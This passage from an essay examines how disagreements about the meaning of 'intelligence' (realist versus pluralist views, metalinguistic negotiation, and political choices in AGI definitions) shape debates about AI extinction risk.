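Chollet looks like a realist in the second row and more like a pluralist in the fourth. In 2019 he explicitly rejected the central realist claim that a single scale applies to every possible agent. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for intermediate positions, so his answers don't refute their account. But if one underlying idea determined all the rest, a person's answer in one row should predict their answers in the others, and Chollet's doesn't.

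Like a pluralist, LeCun denies that intelligence has a single scale, but he predicts that machines will surpass people in every domain. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on optimal problem-solving as an example of realism, yet he has long dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity. Realism may make superintelligence easier to imagine, but whether someone fears it also depends on their beliefs about goals and control.

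The two sides could also test their disagreement about larger models. Stated without the word "intelligence", the question is whether a model that gets better at some tasks also gets better at unrelated tasks that nobody trained it to do. Realists should expect this more often than pluralists do. People may interpret the first few results to suit their expectations, but they can also change their minds, as Chollet did about the date of AGI after models did better on his own test than he had predicted.

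Pluralism doesn't remove the danger either, because the extinction argument doesn't need a full ranking of minds. Oldenburg and colleagues concede that on the pluralist view almost every species that has survived counts as intelligent in its own way, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. Other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, are then more useful for analysis. Proponents should welcome that conclusion, since they want to discuss the danger.

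### Arguing over which definition to adopt

People sometimes keep arguing about a word even when they know they use it differently. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which a speaker uses a word in a certain way to promote that use. In a well-known example, sports fans argue about whether the champion racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. They agree about what the horse did on the track but dispute whether a horse should receive the honour that goes with the word, and no further fact about its racing will settle that.

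LeCun's campaign against "general intelligence" is partly a negotiation of this kind. He and Hassabis mostly understand what the other means by the term. But companies and researchers organise their work around pursuing AGI, and LeCun wants them to pursue something else. Whether they should is a substantive question about engineering and about what people want from machines.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued in 2024 that definitions of AGI contain social and political choices presented as technical ones. OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to economically valuable work. A machine could meet it by outperforming people at most paid jobs while being useless at looking after a sick parent at home, which people mostly do unpaid. Someone chose paid work as the test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many more people to take part in such decisions.

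The definitions in the extinction argument have similar consequences. "Intelligent" is usually a compliment, so people may trust a machine more readily if experts call it superintelligent. Mitchell's usage avoids complimenting a machine that ruins the world, but people who refuse to call such a machine intelligent may underestimate it. Which mistake is worse depends on how the public and politicians respond to the word and how much harm each mistake would do.

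Arguments over how to use a word are also hard to classify, because a dispute about whether a machine deserves to be called intelligent could count as one over definitions or over values. In the podcast study, definitions and values together account for 40% of the root disagreements about human relationships, where guests argued over what deserves to be called a connection, and 15% of those about extinction. Even if all of these were really arguments about which words to use, most of the recorded disagreement would still be about causes, forecasts and facts, though some of the causal claims rest on views of what intelligence is.
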